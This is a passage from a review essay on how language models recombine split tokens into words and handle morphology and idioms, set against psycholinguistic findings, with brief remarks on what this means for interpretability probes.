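of the gap. No other single part of any layer had as large an effect. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second.) In the second design, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while a patch to the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second.

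The attention patch also made the model's top prediction match the one for the intact word more often, in 27.6% of cases instead of 3.5%. A patch from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%. When the two inputs were ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. Early attention always brings in information from neighbouring tokens, but it matters far more when the tokens belong to one word.

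These results place the process much earlier than Kaplan and colleagues did in the same model, Llama-2-7B. By layer 2, the activation at the last token of a two-token word already contains enough information to close 80% of the gap, whereas Kaplan's comparison with the vocabulary worked best at layer 15. Patching finds where the information arrives, while the comparison finds where it resembles an entry in the token vocabulary. A word-level state can evidently exist many layers before a particular readout detects it.

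### Does the model look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second stage as retrieval, in which the MLPs use the information attention has gathered from the tokens to look up a stored representation of the word. In their tests with misspelled words, the full word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the activation as a whole. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had almost no effect.

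That test is partly circular because it deletes whatever looks like the word and then checks whether the word can still be found. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. The model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed those matching the country's name. The MLP outputs clearly matter, but they would matter just as much if the model computed each word from scratch.

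Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP output of layer 1 by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined, with no threshold or sudden step. They take this to rule out lookup of discrete entries and conclude that the MLP composes the word continuously.

This conclusion is too strong, because α changes the output after any lookup has already happened. Suppose the state for the intact word is (1, 1) and the activation before the MLP acts is (0, 1). The MLP finds a stored entry, (1, 0), and adds all of it. With the factor α, the activation becomes (α, 1), and its cosine similarity to (1, 1) is as follows:

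| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The curve rises smoothly and then falls, as in the experiment, even though the lookup was all or nothing. A better test would vary the MLP's input by blending the attention signals from "po" and "err" in different proportions, to see whether the output moves gradually from "poor" to "error" or jumps.

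The "lookup" and "composition" accounts are also more similar than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which a word may come from adding several vectors and from more than one layer. Both groups' evidence supports an early word-level state that affects behaviour, but neither group has shown whether the model keeps a separate entry for each word.

### Longer words, other models and other languages

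Models need a few more layers to recombine a word that is split into more tokens. Llama-2-7B reached the 80% mark by layer 6 for words split into six tokens. The middle tokens pass information about the first token to the last, and each can partly compensate when another fails.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers needed depended on how a model represents word order. Two-token words took one to three layers to reach 80% in models whose attention uses the distance between tokens (rotary encoding), and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found structure for detokenization in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model. But in the large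 versions of GPT-2 that Busigin and Pinter tested, most detokenization happened in later layers.

A simple probe can predict whether the process will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the top and bottom fifths of splits by canonicity and used the difference between their average activations as a direction. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, this direction separated new successes from new failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. A direction fitted on words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures would be lower if the test had included the middle 60% of splits, which are harder to classify. A monitor could still use such a probe to warn that the model may have misread a word.

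All of this covers only English words that also exist as single tokens. Models depend most on detokenization for technical terms, rare words and most names, which don't exist as single tokens. Busigin and Pinter say it is an open question whether the same mechanism handles these words.

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied words that the tokenizer actually splits, in fourteen languages. Splitting is more severe outside English. The Qwen3 tokenizer, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, a language of India, as for the same text in English. They used Patchscopes on parts of words as well as whole ones. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes yields "Lay" from the first layer at "ay", and "Layla" from the fifth layer at "la". They saw similar steps in several languages, including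 Gujarati, and concluded that the inner lexicon contains intermediate pieces as well as whole words.

A word piece such as "the" has no single state, because the model produces different activations for it in "they" and "either". New vocabulary entries built from these states worked badly for languages the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic, probably because the underlying activations were weaker. A probe that reads a word-level state well in English may therefore have a much weaker signal to read in Amharic.

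In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models text split into single characters. They counted a normal token as recovered at a layer if it was among the five closest vocabulary entries at any position. Recovering four of the five tokens in "What is natural gas?" would give a recovery score of 80%. The best layer scored 96% to 97% in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 51% to 55% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 56% to 71% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

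Two interventions suggest that the models use the tokens they recover. When Yang and colleagues removed the component of each activation along the direction of the recovered token, starting in the early layers, the models answered fewer questions correctly. Preventing characters of the same token from attending to each other in the first five layers reduced recovery. But the peak recovery score does not reliably predict performance across models. Llama scored higher than Qwen, but character-level input reduced its accuracy by 31 to 36 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for Qwen. Recovery in the early layers tracked performance better, but only among models of the same family.

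The name "word recovery" is also slightly too strong, because the targets were the tokenizer's own tokens, some of which are only parts of words. Longer tokens were harder to recover, most of all in Qwen, where the score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for those with five or more characters.

### A word as a list of vectors

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) proposed representing a word with one vector per token, whereas the work so far looks for a word in one activation. They noted that fewer than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary are single tokens in most models, so a theory of concepts based on single tokens leaves out nearly all of them. They define a word as a frame, an ordered sequence of vectors in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors are those a model uses to score candidate output tokens.

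Order matters because the same tokens can make different words. "Ad" and "mit" form the English word "admit", and in reverse order they form "mitad", Spanish for "half". If the vector for "ad" is (1, 0) and the vector for "mit" is (0, 1), both words have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). The frame method instead takes the dot product of the two words' first vectors and of their second vectors, adds the results, and divides by the square root of the product of the words' lengths in tokens. The similarity of "admit" to itself is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and its similarity to "mitad" is (0 + 0)/2 = 0. The method represents a concept such as "vegetarian" as a kind of average of the frames for words like "meatless" and "herbivore".

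Valois and colleagues found that over 99% of words satisfy the independence condition. This is weak evidence that models represent words as frames, because two to four different vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always be independent, whatever they represent. They also found that words align with the frames for their own concepts, while random frames don't. But each concept frame was an average that included those same words, so some alignment was guaranteed.

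The proposal also leaves out detokenization. It describes the vectors available at the output, before anything has merged them, but not what the middle layers do. Comparing frames position by position would also make "ad|vanced" and "advance|d" quite different, although they spell the same word. Frames are a reasonable way to describe multi-token words and to steer a model's output, which Valois and colleagues also did, but they aren't yet evidence about where to probe.

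### Separate routes for tokens and concepts

A model that has built a word-level state still needs the tokens, because it may have to reproduce them exactly. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own weights. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models copy tokens and word-level information through different heads. Earlier researchers had found induction heads, which copy repeated text by finding its earlier occurrence and raising the probability of the token that came next. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads, and identified a second type, concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

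To find the second type, they used words like "waxwing", which the model receives as three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of "w" when "w" is next. If a head also raises the probability of "ax", one token further ahead, it is probably copying the whole word. The heads that did this most strongly tended to attend to the last token of the word's earlier occurrence, where the detokenization experiments had found word-level information. Token induction heads tended to attend to the next token to copy.

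Disabling each type in Llama-2-7B had a different effect:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Still works |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Still works | Accuracy drops |

With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines". Given a Python loop, Llama-3-8B wrote shorter code that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can understand a written word without being able to read it letter by letter. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". This similarity in behaviour doesn't show that people and models use the same mechanism. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models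 they tested.

The concept heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". For this set of words, the experiment supports the third claim of the matching assumption more directly than any probe score could, because the same internal state led to the right word in another language.

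But that state shares its activation with information about spelling. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) separated the two with a concept filter and a token filter, each made by combining the weights of the 80 strongest heads of that type. They tested the filters on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word to the result should be Beijing. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with raw activations from Llama-2-7B and 80% with the concept filter. The token filter worked better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

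A linear probe normally gets the raw activation, so it can pick up nuisance properties such as spelling. Form and meaning also aren't always easy to separate. The model could get from "cow" to "cows" with either filter, but from "search" to "searches" only with the token filter, perhaps because the verb ending mostly marks agreement with the subject and adds little meaning.

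## Are complex words stored whole or built from morphemes?

Someone who knows "teach" and "-er" could build "teacher" each time it comes up, or store it as a whole word. Complex words come from inflection, which makes forms of one word, such as "walk" and "walked", or derivation, which makes new words, such as "happiness" from "happy". A probe for deception has to handle both, because its inputs will include "deceive", "deceived" and "deception". If a model connects these words through a shared part, a probe trained on one of them is more likely to detect the others.

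### Taking words apart

Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, found that people took longer to reject "juvenate" as a nonword than "pertoire". Both come from removing "re-" from a real word, but only "juvenate" is a stem, because "re-" is a prefix in "rejuvenate" and not in "repertoire". People also took longer to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire". Taft and Forster concluded that readers remove a prefix before they look a word up, and that the mental lexicon has an entry for the stem.

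People may treat nonwords unusually because there is no whole word to retrieve. But another of the experiments used real words such as "vent", which is also the stem of "prevent". People took longer to accept these as words when they were more common as stems than as words on their own.

Words that share a history aren't always connected in the mental lexicon. In *Abstractness and Transparency in the Mental Lexicon*, Marslen-Wilson, Tyler and colleagues (1992) played people a spoken word and, just as it ended, showed them a written one and asked whether it was a real word (a lexical decision). Switching from sound to print was meant to rule out effects of shared letters or sounds. The table gives an example of each type of pair, with average response times in milliseconds.

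| Heard, then seen | After this word | After an unrelated word | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly, friend | 539 | 583 | 44 |
| vanity, vain | 572 | 608 | 36 |
| termite, term | 647 | 638 | −9 |
| punishment, punish | 554 | 595 | 41 |
| department, depart | 575 | 574 | −1 |
| excitable, excitement | 580 | 591 | 11 |
| unfasten, refasten | 576 | 635 | 59 |

Marslen-Wilson and colleagues concluded that people store "punishment" as a stem linked to a suffix, but "department" as if it had no parts. They found that "vanity" helped people recognise "vain" despite the change of vowel. "Termite" didn't help with "term", and neither did "department" with "depart", although the last two words are historically related.

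"Punish" and "punishment" also have similar meanings, so the gain could be the same effect that makes "nurse" easier to recognise after "doctor". The last two rows are evidence against this. Pairs like "excitable" and "excitement" are also related in meaning but showed no reliable gain, while pairs like "unfasten" and "refasten" showed a large one. The proposed explanation is that suffixes on the same stem compete, so hearing "excitable" suppresses "excitement", but this is an extra assumption introduced to explain these results.

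German speakers show a different pattern. "Verstehen" (understand) helps them recognise "stehen" (stand), just as "aufstehen" (stand up) does, even though its meaning has little to do with standing. So whether people connect words only when their meanings are related may depend on the language.

### Why "corner" primes "corn"

*The broth in my brother's brothel* (Rastle, Davis and New, 2004) used masked priming, which shows one word too briefly for most people to report it, then a second word for them to recognise. Seeing "cleaner" made "clean" easier to recognise, as expected. "Corner" also helped with "corn", although their meanings are unrelated. "Brothel" didn't help with "broth". The difference is that "corner" looks like a stem plus "-er", whereas "-el" isn't a familiar English suffix.

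*Morphological decomposition based on the analysis of orthography* (Rastle and Davis, 2008) reviews the evidence and argues that reading begins with a rapid split into morphemes based on spelling alone. This fits the result for "department" if people first split a word by its form and then discard the split when the parts don't explain the meaning. As with "bugs", the result depends on the timing of the test. Later experiments found the early effect for pairs like "archer" and "arch" at 36, 48 and 72 milliseconds.

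Results with nonwords complicate this account. "Maskity" and "maskond" help people recognise "mask" about equally, even though only "-ity" is a suffix. Readers may notice any familiar word at the start of a string. If so, "brothel" might fail to help people recognise "broth" because the two words compete, whereas "maskond" isn't a word and can't compete with "mask".

### Storage and composition in parallel

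Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, found that the frequency of a common noun's plural affects how quickly readers recognize it, even after accounting for the frequency of the stem. This shouldn't happen if readers always build plurals from their parts, so they concluded that people store those plurals whole. In their dual-route model, a reader tries to retrieve the whole word and to build it from its parts at the same time, and responds when the faster route finishes.

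Suppose each route takes either 500 or 700 milliseconds, with equal chances and independently of the other. Each route averages 600, but the reader has to wait 700 only when both are slow, so the average response takes

0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 700 = 550 milliseconds.

For a rarer word, retrieving the stored form might take 700 or 900 milliseconds. Composition is always faster, so the average is 600 milliseconds, and making the word even rarer doesn't change it. The model therefore predicts that a word's own frequency matters only when retrieval is sometimes faster than composition.

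It also predicts a smaller frequency effect when composition is fast. The Dutch ending "-en" marks plural nouns but is more often a verb ending, so readers should need extra time to build a noun with it. As expected, the frequency of the whole form affected responses to nouns but not to verbs. Baayen and colleagues fitted the pattern of response times with essentially one adjustable number, the speed of composition.

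On the dual-route account, readers take apart "brides", which is less common than "bride", but retrieve "peas" whole because it is more common than "pea" (Reifegerste, Meyer and Zwitserlood, 2017, *Inflectional complexity and experience affect plural processing in younger and older readers*). *The processing of singular and plural nouns in English, French, and Dutch* (Gimenes, Brysbaert and New, 2016) analysed very large sets of response times and found that the cut-off between these two kinds of plural differed between the three languages.

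The main objection is that a learned mapping can produce frequency effects without stored words, as in the "cup", "cut" and "cub" example. Baayen's later paper, *An Amorphous Model for Morphological Processing in Visual Comprehension* (2011), describes a learned mapping that reproduces these effects for complex words and even phrases. The Dutch results are therefore good evidence that experience with a particular plural matters, but weaker evidence that people store an entry for it.

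The other half of the dual-route account, the morpheme, has problems too. Cuonzo (2025), in *Disentangling Morphosyntax from Morphophonology*, notes that theoretical linguists have widely abandoned the idea of a smallest unit that pairs a form with a meaning. The plurals "oxen", "bacteria" and "fish" share a grammatical feature with "dogs" but not its ending, so many linguists now separate the feature from the sounds that express it. People do seem to represent something about the plural ending beyond its sound, because hearing "crimes" helps them recognise "trees" more than hearing "cleanse" does, even though "cleanse" ends in the same sound. But this result doesn't show whether the effect comes from the shared plural feature or the shared ending.

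### Inflection and word identity inside models

A model's activation for "walked" could be close to its activation for "walk", which has the same dictionary form, or for "jumped", which has the same inflection. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes for both properties at every layer of 25 models, covering six languages. They used the activation at the last token of each word.

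Linear probes for inflection were about 90% to 100% accurate throughout the network in English, and about 80% to 90% accurate in Turkish, which builds long words from many suffixes. Probes for the dictionary form did well in the early layers, but their accuracy fell in later ones, dropping from 95% to 25% in Turkish.

To check for memorisation, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label, trained the same kind of probe on these labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for dictionary form. So even the accurate early probes are poor evidence that the model groups "walk" with "walked", because a probe that can recognise "walked" can learn any label for it, including a random one. A better test would train the probe on some forms of a verb and test it on others. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the difference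 between the two tasks may be partly due to there being far more dictionary forms than inflections.

The inflection result is stronger but could still depend partly on spelling, because the last token of a regular form often contains the inflectional ending. Training a probe on regular plurals and testing it on "oxen" or the plural "fish" would show whether it detects plurality or only the "-s" ending.

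Li and Subramani also moved activations from one inflection towards another, for example from "jumped" towards "jumping", which usually changed the probe's prediction. They measured the effect only with the probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have written a different word.

### Rules or analogies?

Invented words can show how a speaker extends a pattern. Most English speakers would turn "friquish" into "friquishness" and "tegornable" into "tegornability". "Cormasive" is harder to predict, because adjectives ending in "-ive" can take either suffix, as in "sensitivity" and "aggressiveness".

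Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave such words to GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public. They fitted two psychological models to the same text and asked which one better predicted GPT-J's choices. One learns rules such as "add -ness after -ish" and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other works by analogy. For a new adjective x, its support for "-ness" is

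S = Σ n(w)·sim(x, w),

where the sum covers all known adjectives w that have a noun in "-ness", sim measures similarity of form, and n(w) is a weight. The model calculates the support for "-ity" in the same way and chooses the higher total. If it counts each distinct word once, n(w) is always 1. If it counts occurrences, n(w) is the number of times the noun appears in the text.

The predicted noun for "pepulative" depends on whether we count distinct words or occurrences. Adjectives ending in "-lative" form 88 nouns with "-ity" and 27 with "-ness", so counting distinct words favours "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness", from a very similar adjective, appears 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26, so counting occurrences favours "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred.

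Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings. The two psychological models made the same predictions for "-able" and "-ish", so only "-ive" and "-ous" could distinguish them. The table shows how often each version of the models agreed with GPT-J and with the majority choice of 22 English speakers.

| | GPT-J, -ive | GPT-J, -ous | People, -ive | People, -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
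| Analogy, distinct words | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
| Analogy, occurrences | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Rules, distinct words | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, occurrences | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |

An analogy model that counts every occurrence of a word fits GPT-J best, while one that counts each distinct word once fits people best. Both margins are small. For "-ive", the difference between the best analogy model and the best rule model of GPT-J was not statistically significant, and the lead of four percentage points in predicting people's responses is only two words out of 50.

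GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took real adjectives with only one attested noun and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the alternative. The preference was stronger for nouns that appeared more than 100 times in the training text than for those that appeared at most ten times. This held for every adjective ending, even "-less", which almost always takes "-ness". They concluded that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these endings.

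That claim is too strong. A rule that ignores individual words predicts no frequency effect, but a language model is trained to predict text, so it should give familiar strings a higher probability whether or not it also has a rule. The frequency effect also doesn't show that GPT-J stores examples, because the objection to the dual-route account applies here too. The experiments do show that GPT-J's choices depend heavily on how often particular words appeared in its training data.

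People seem to depend on this less. GPT-J's choices matched the human majority's on 63% of the "-ive" words and 50% of the "-ous" words, and GPT-4's matched on 44% and 40%. People also rate rare words as more familiar when they can recognise the parts, as in "precancellation", but among 2,835 rare words, GPT-J assigned slightly lower probabilities to those with recognisable parts. However, probability is an imperfect substitute for a familiarity rating, and both models are several generations old.

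### When tokens ignore morphemes

GPT tokenizers split "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", which doesn't follow the boundaries of "code" or "-ing". They use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (the units in which computers store text) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, regardless of meaning.

These tokens can still be informative. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) used word embeddings to measure similarity of meaning between pairs of words in 41 languages. They compared pairs that share a token ("baton" and "bathe" share "bat"), pairs that share an ordinary string of the same length ("baton" and "glutton" share "ton"), and random pairs ("baton" and "dog"). With GPT-4's tokenizer, the average similarity for Tagalog was 0.201 for pairs sharing a token, 0.178 for pairs sharing an ordinary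 string and 0.135 for random pairs.

Tokens can reflect morphology without being morphemes, as "enc" does in "encodings" and "encodified". When two words shared both a token and a morpheme, the token and the morpheme were identical only 21% of the time for GPT-2's tokenizer and 42% for GPT-4o's. This may help explain why, as Haslett and Cai report, tokens that match morphemes improve models in some experiments and make little difference in others.

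The benefit depends on the writing system. GPT-4's tokens carried reliably more information than ordinary strings only in languages with Latin or Cyrillic script. Arabic letters take two bytes each, and a token can be a single byte. In the Arabic sample, 63% of words began with the same byte, so that byte carries almost no information about a word's meaning. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary removed much of this disadvantage. All these measurements concern the information available in tokens, which a model might not use.

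*Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, 2025) tested whether tokenization distorts word meaning in the models themselves, using 17 languages other than English. It compared pairs of words that share a token, such as the French "aspirine" and "morphine", which both end in "ine", with pairs that don't. GPT-4o's ratings of how closely two words were related correlated with the similarity between their word embeddings at 0.22 for pairs with no shared token, but at 0.05 for pairs with one. GPT-4o tended to overrate unrelated words that shared a token. For similarity between Llama 3's activations, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14. The Llama measure partly builds in this effect, because it averages the similarity of every token in one word to every token in the other, including "ine" to "ine". The ratings don't have this problem, so they are better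 evidence that tokenization distorts meaning.

Shared tokens also affect how people process words. Haslett and colleagues found that people recognised a word faster after another word with the same final token, beyond what the number of shared letters predicted. Some of these tokens may be suffixes, in which case this is ordinary morphological priming. Their word-association data avoid that problem by using only English words with a single morpheme. When a word had few close neighbours in meaning, people's associations shared more tokens with it, and overlap in other strings of letters did not improve the prediction. Frequent letter sequences may therefore affect readers even when the sequences have no meaning.

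### Frequency before and after the model starts

Both people and language models tend to handle common words whole and rare words in parts, but for different reasons. GPT-4o receives "interdisciplinary" as one token and "intradisciplinary" as three: "intr", "ad" and "isciplinary". The two words share no tokens, so the model has to learn that they differ only in their prefix, which an English reader can see.

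In the dual-route account, a reader can retrieve a word whole and build it from morphemes at the same time, and experience with the word affects which route finishes first. A tokenizer splits each word before the model processes it, based on how often strings occur in the tokenizer's training text. The fact that a model receives common words whole therefore reflects the tokenizer and doesn't show how the model stores them.

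Models are better compared with people by what happens after tokenization, where the two partly agree. Probes can read inflection from many layers of a model, and GPT-J, like people, extends variable patterns in a way that fits analogy at least as well as rules. But there is only weak evidence that models connect related words through a shared stem, and unrelated words can look too similar because they share a token. This is a greater risk outside English, where most words have several tokens. A probe trained on a small set of French texts could learn to respond partly to a token like "ine", and would then give false alarms on unrelated words that contain it.

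## Are idioms and common phrases stored as single units?

"Spill the beans" means to reveal a secret, but someone who knew only the words "spill" and "beans" couldn't work that out, so English speakers have to learn the whole phrase. *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases* (Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen, 2006) cites an estimate that the number of fixed expressions people know, including names and titles, is at least of the same order of magnitude as the number of words they know.

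A probe for leaked secrets should respond to "spill the beans" when it means revealing a secret, but not when a cook literally spills beans. Whether it can do this depends on how the model processes the phrase, particularly whether the literal meaning remains after the figurative one forms.

### From idioms to ordinary phrases

Multiword expressions, which behave in some way as one unit, differ in how much of their meaning comes from their words. Idioms such as "spill the beans" get little of their meaning from their words. Compounds vary widely. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024) gives examples that people rated from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the words fully explain the compound. "Fairy tale" averaged 1.9, "insurance policy" 4.4 and "birth rate" 4.7. A name like "Star Wars" refers to one particular thing, whatever its words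 mean. Frequent phrases like "don't have to worry" mean exactly what their words suggest.

People must store something about an idiom, a name or an opaque compound, because they can't work out its meaning from its parts. They could build phrases like "birth rate" or "don't have to worry" from their parts each time, so evidence that people store such phrases has to come from how they process them.

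### When does a listener recognise an idiom?

Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, asked people to decide whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People responded faster to idioms than to matched ordinary phrases, across different categories of idiom and regardless of how strongly the words in a phrase predicted each other. Swinney and Cutler concluded that idioms have entries in the mental lexicon, as words do. *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing* (2008) groups this proposal with theories that treat idioms as "long words".

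But idioms have more internal structure than long words do. The past-tense ending goes inside the phrase, as in "spilled the beans". "The beans were spilled" keeps the figurative meaning, while "the bucket was kicked" loses it. In some idioms, the parts also carry parts of the meaning. "Spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to the secret, but nothing in "kick the bucket" corresponds to a part of dying.

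Cacciari and Tabossi (1988), in *The comprehension of idioms*, used the method from Swinney's "bugs" experiment to investigate when an idiom's figurative meaning becomes active. If the idiom was predictable before it ended, listeners responded faster to words related to its figurative meaning than to words related to its literal meaning. If they couldn't recognise the idiom until its last word, they responded faster to words related to that word's literal meaning. According to Sprenger and colleagues, the figurative meaning of these idioms became active about 300 milliseconds later.

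Cacciari and Tabossi explained this with the configuration hypothesis. Listeners interpret each word literally until they have heard enough to recognise the configuration of words as an idiom, and only then retrieve its figurative meaning. A listener who expects "beans" after "spill the" should therefore have the idea of revealing a secret in mind as the phrase ends, while one who expects "milk" should briefly think of beans as food first.

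An idiom's key is the point at which a listener has heard enough to recognize it. Sprenger and colleagues object that the hypothesis gives no reliable way to find the key in a new idiom. They suggest instead that each word adds some activation to the idiom until the total passes a threshold.

### One entry that uses ordinary words

Sprenger and colleagues tested whether speakers retrieve an idiom's words separately. Sixteen Dutch students learned which phrase to say when they saw each name. Some phrases were idioms, such as "viel buiten de boot" (literally "fell outside the boat", meaning "was left out of a group"). Others were literal phrases with the same noun, such as "ging met de boot" ("took the boat"). As the name appeared, the students heard either the noun from the phrase or an unrelated word. The table shows how many milliseconds they took to start speaking.

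| Phrase | After an unrelated word | After the noun | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 890 | 833 | 57 |
| Idiom | 922 | 807 | 115 |

The noun helped with both kinds of phrase, which suggests that speakers retrieve it as a separate word even in an idiom. The gain was twice as large for idioms. Sprenger and colleagues explain this by proposing that the words of an idiom share an entry, so "boat" activates the idiom, which then activates "fell" and "outside". In the literal phrase, "boat" has no such link to "took".

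A simpler possibility is that the noun was a better reminder of the idiom than of the literal phrase, because the students had known the idioms for years and the literal phrases for a few minutes. Strong associations between an idiom's words could produce the same result even if the idiom isn't stored as a single unit.

Two further experiments examined the literal meanings of words in idioms. Students saw the beginning of an idiom, such as "Jan fell through the", and completed it with "basket" (in Dutch, this means that Jan was exposed). Hearing another word for a basket shortly before the text appeared made them 76 milliseconds faster than hearing an unrelated word. So the idiom seems to contain the ordinary word "basket", with its usual connections.

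In the last experiment, the students prepared to complete the idiom but sometimes had to read out a different word instead. When that word appeared 200 milliseconds after the idiom fragment, they read it 11 milliseconds faster if it was related to the literal meaning of the missing noun. By 300 milliseconds the advantage had disappeared. This small, brief effect is the more direct evidence that producing an idiom activates the literal meanings of its words.

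Sprenger and colleagues fit these results into Levelt's theory of speaking by adding a superlemma, a grammatical entry for the whole idiom. For "spill the beans" it would work like this:

1. The speaker wants to convey that someone revealed a secret. The superlemma competes for selection with words such as "reveal" and "tell", just as "escort" competes with its rivals.
2. Once selected, the superlemma activates the ordinary lemmas for "spill", "the" and "beans", and specifies how they fit together.
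3. The lemma for "beans" passes some activation back to the concept of beans, so a related word such as "peas" briefly becomes easier to say.

An earlier model by Cutting and Bock linked the idiom's concept directly to its words and to a general sentence pattern. Sprenger and colleagues point out that such a pattern can't distinguish "a wolf in sheep's clothing" from "a sheep in wolf's clothing", because both have two nouns in the same slots. A superlemma records which noun goes where, but Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between the two models. More broadly, Findlay and Carrol (2019), in *Semantic richness and idiom processing*, report wide agreement that idioms have at least some representation in the mental lexicon.

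### Why common phrases are faster

Arnon and Snider (2010), in *More than words*, tested whether people recognize common phrases faster even when the meaning can be worked out from the individual words. They showed people four-word sequences and asked whether each was a possible English phrase. People responded faster to "don't have to worry" than to the less common "don't have to wait". The frequency of the individual words and of shorter sequences within the phrase couldn't explain the difference.

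It is tempting to conclude that people store "don't have to worry" as a unit, but a reader who only predicts the next word would show the same effect. Suppose someone has come across "don't have to" 1,000 times, followed by "worry" 100 times and by "wait" 20 times. The first phrase is five times as frequent as the second. The reader's prediction for the last word differs by the same factor:

P(worry | don't have to) / P(wait | don't have to) = (100/1,000) / (20/1,000) = 5.

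The phrases differ only in their last word, so the ratio of their frequencies equals the ratio of their last words' probabilities given the words before. Comparisons of this kind therefore can't show whether a phrase is stored as a unit or its last word is predicted well. Elman's network learns predictions like these, though it has no entries even for words.

The frequency effect also appeared across the whole range from rare to common phrases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people store only the common ones. The dual-route model of Dutch plurals predicts no frequency effect among the rarest forms, and the same should hold for phrases. Either people store nearly every phrase they come across, or frequency effects don't require stored units. Arnon and Snider concluded more cautiously that people learn and store information about how often phrases occur. A prediction of the next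 word based on the previous three contains that information.

A similar objection applies to the speed with which people process idioms. Swinney and Cutler varied how strongly the words predicted each other, but several words of a familiar idiom together may also make the rest easy to predict.

### Where a model forms the figurative meaning

Frequency effects are even less informative in language models than in people, since the models learn by predicting text. But researchers can change a model's internal state in the middle of a phrase and see what happens to the meaning, which they can't do with people.

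Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, did this for eight idioms in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The method works as follows for "a piece of cake":

1. Run the model on "That was a piece of cake", on "That was easy", and on altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake", which have almost the same literal meaning but aren't idioms.
2. At each layer, measure the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the one for "That was easy". By layer 4, counting from zero, it was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered versions.
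3. In the idiom run, replace the signals between tokens one at a time with those from an altered run. Keep a list of those whose replacement changes the similarity noticeably.

Attention carried information between the idiom's words mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning formed in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last token. If "spill the beans" works the same way, the activation at "beans" first receives information about "spill" and then comes to represent revealing a secret. This order resembles the two stages of detokenization.

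One attention head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms. To find out whether it detects idioms in general, Gomes looked at its queries and keys. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the token whose key has the highest dot product with the query. The table shows the dot products for four idioms, with queries in the rows and keys in the columns.

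| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | **72** | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | **81** | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | **70** | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | **81** |

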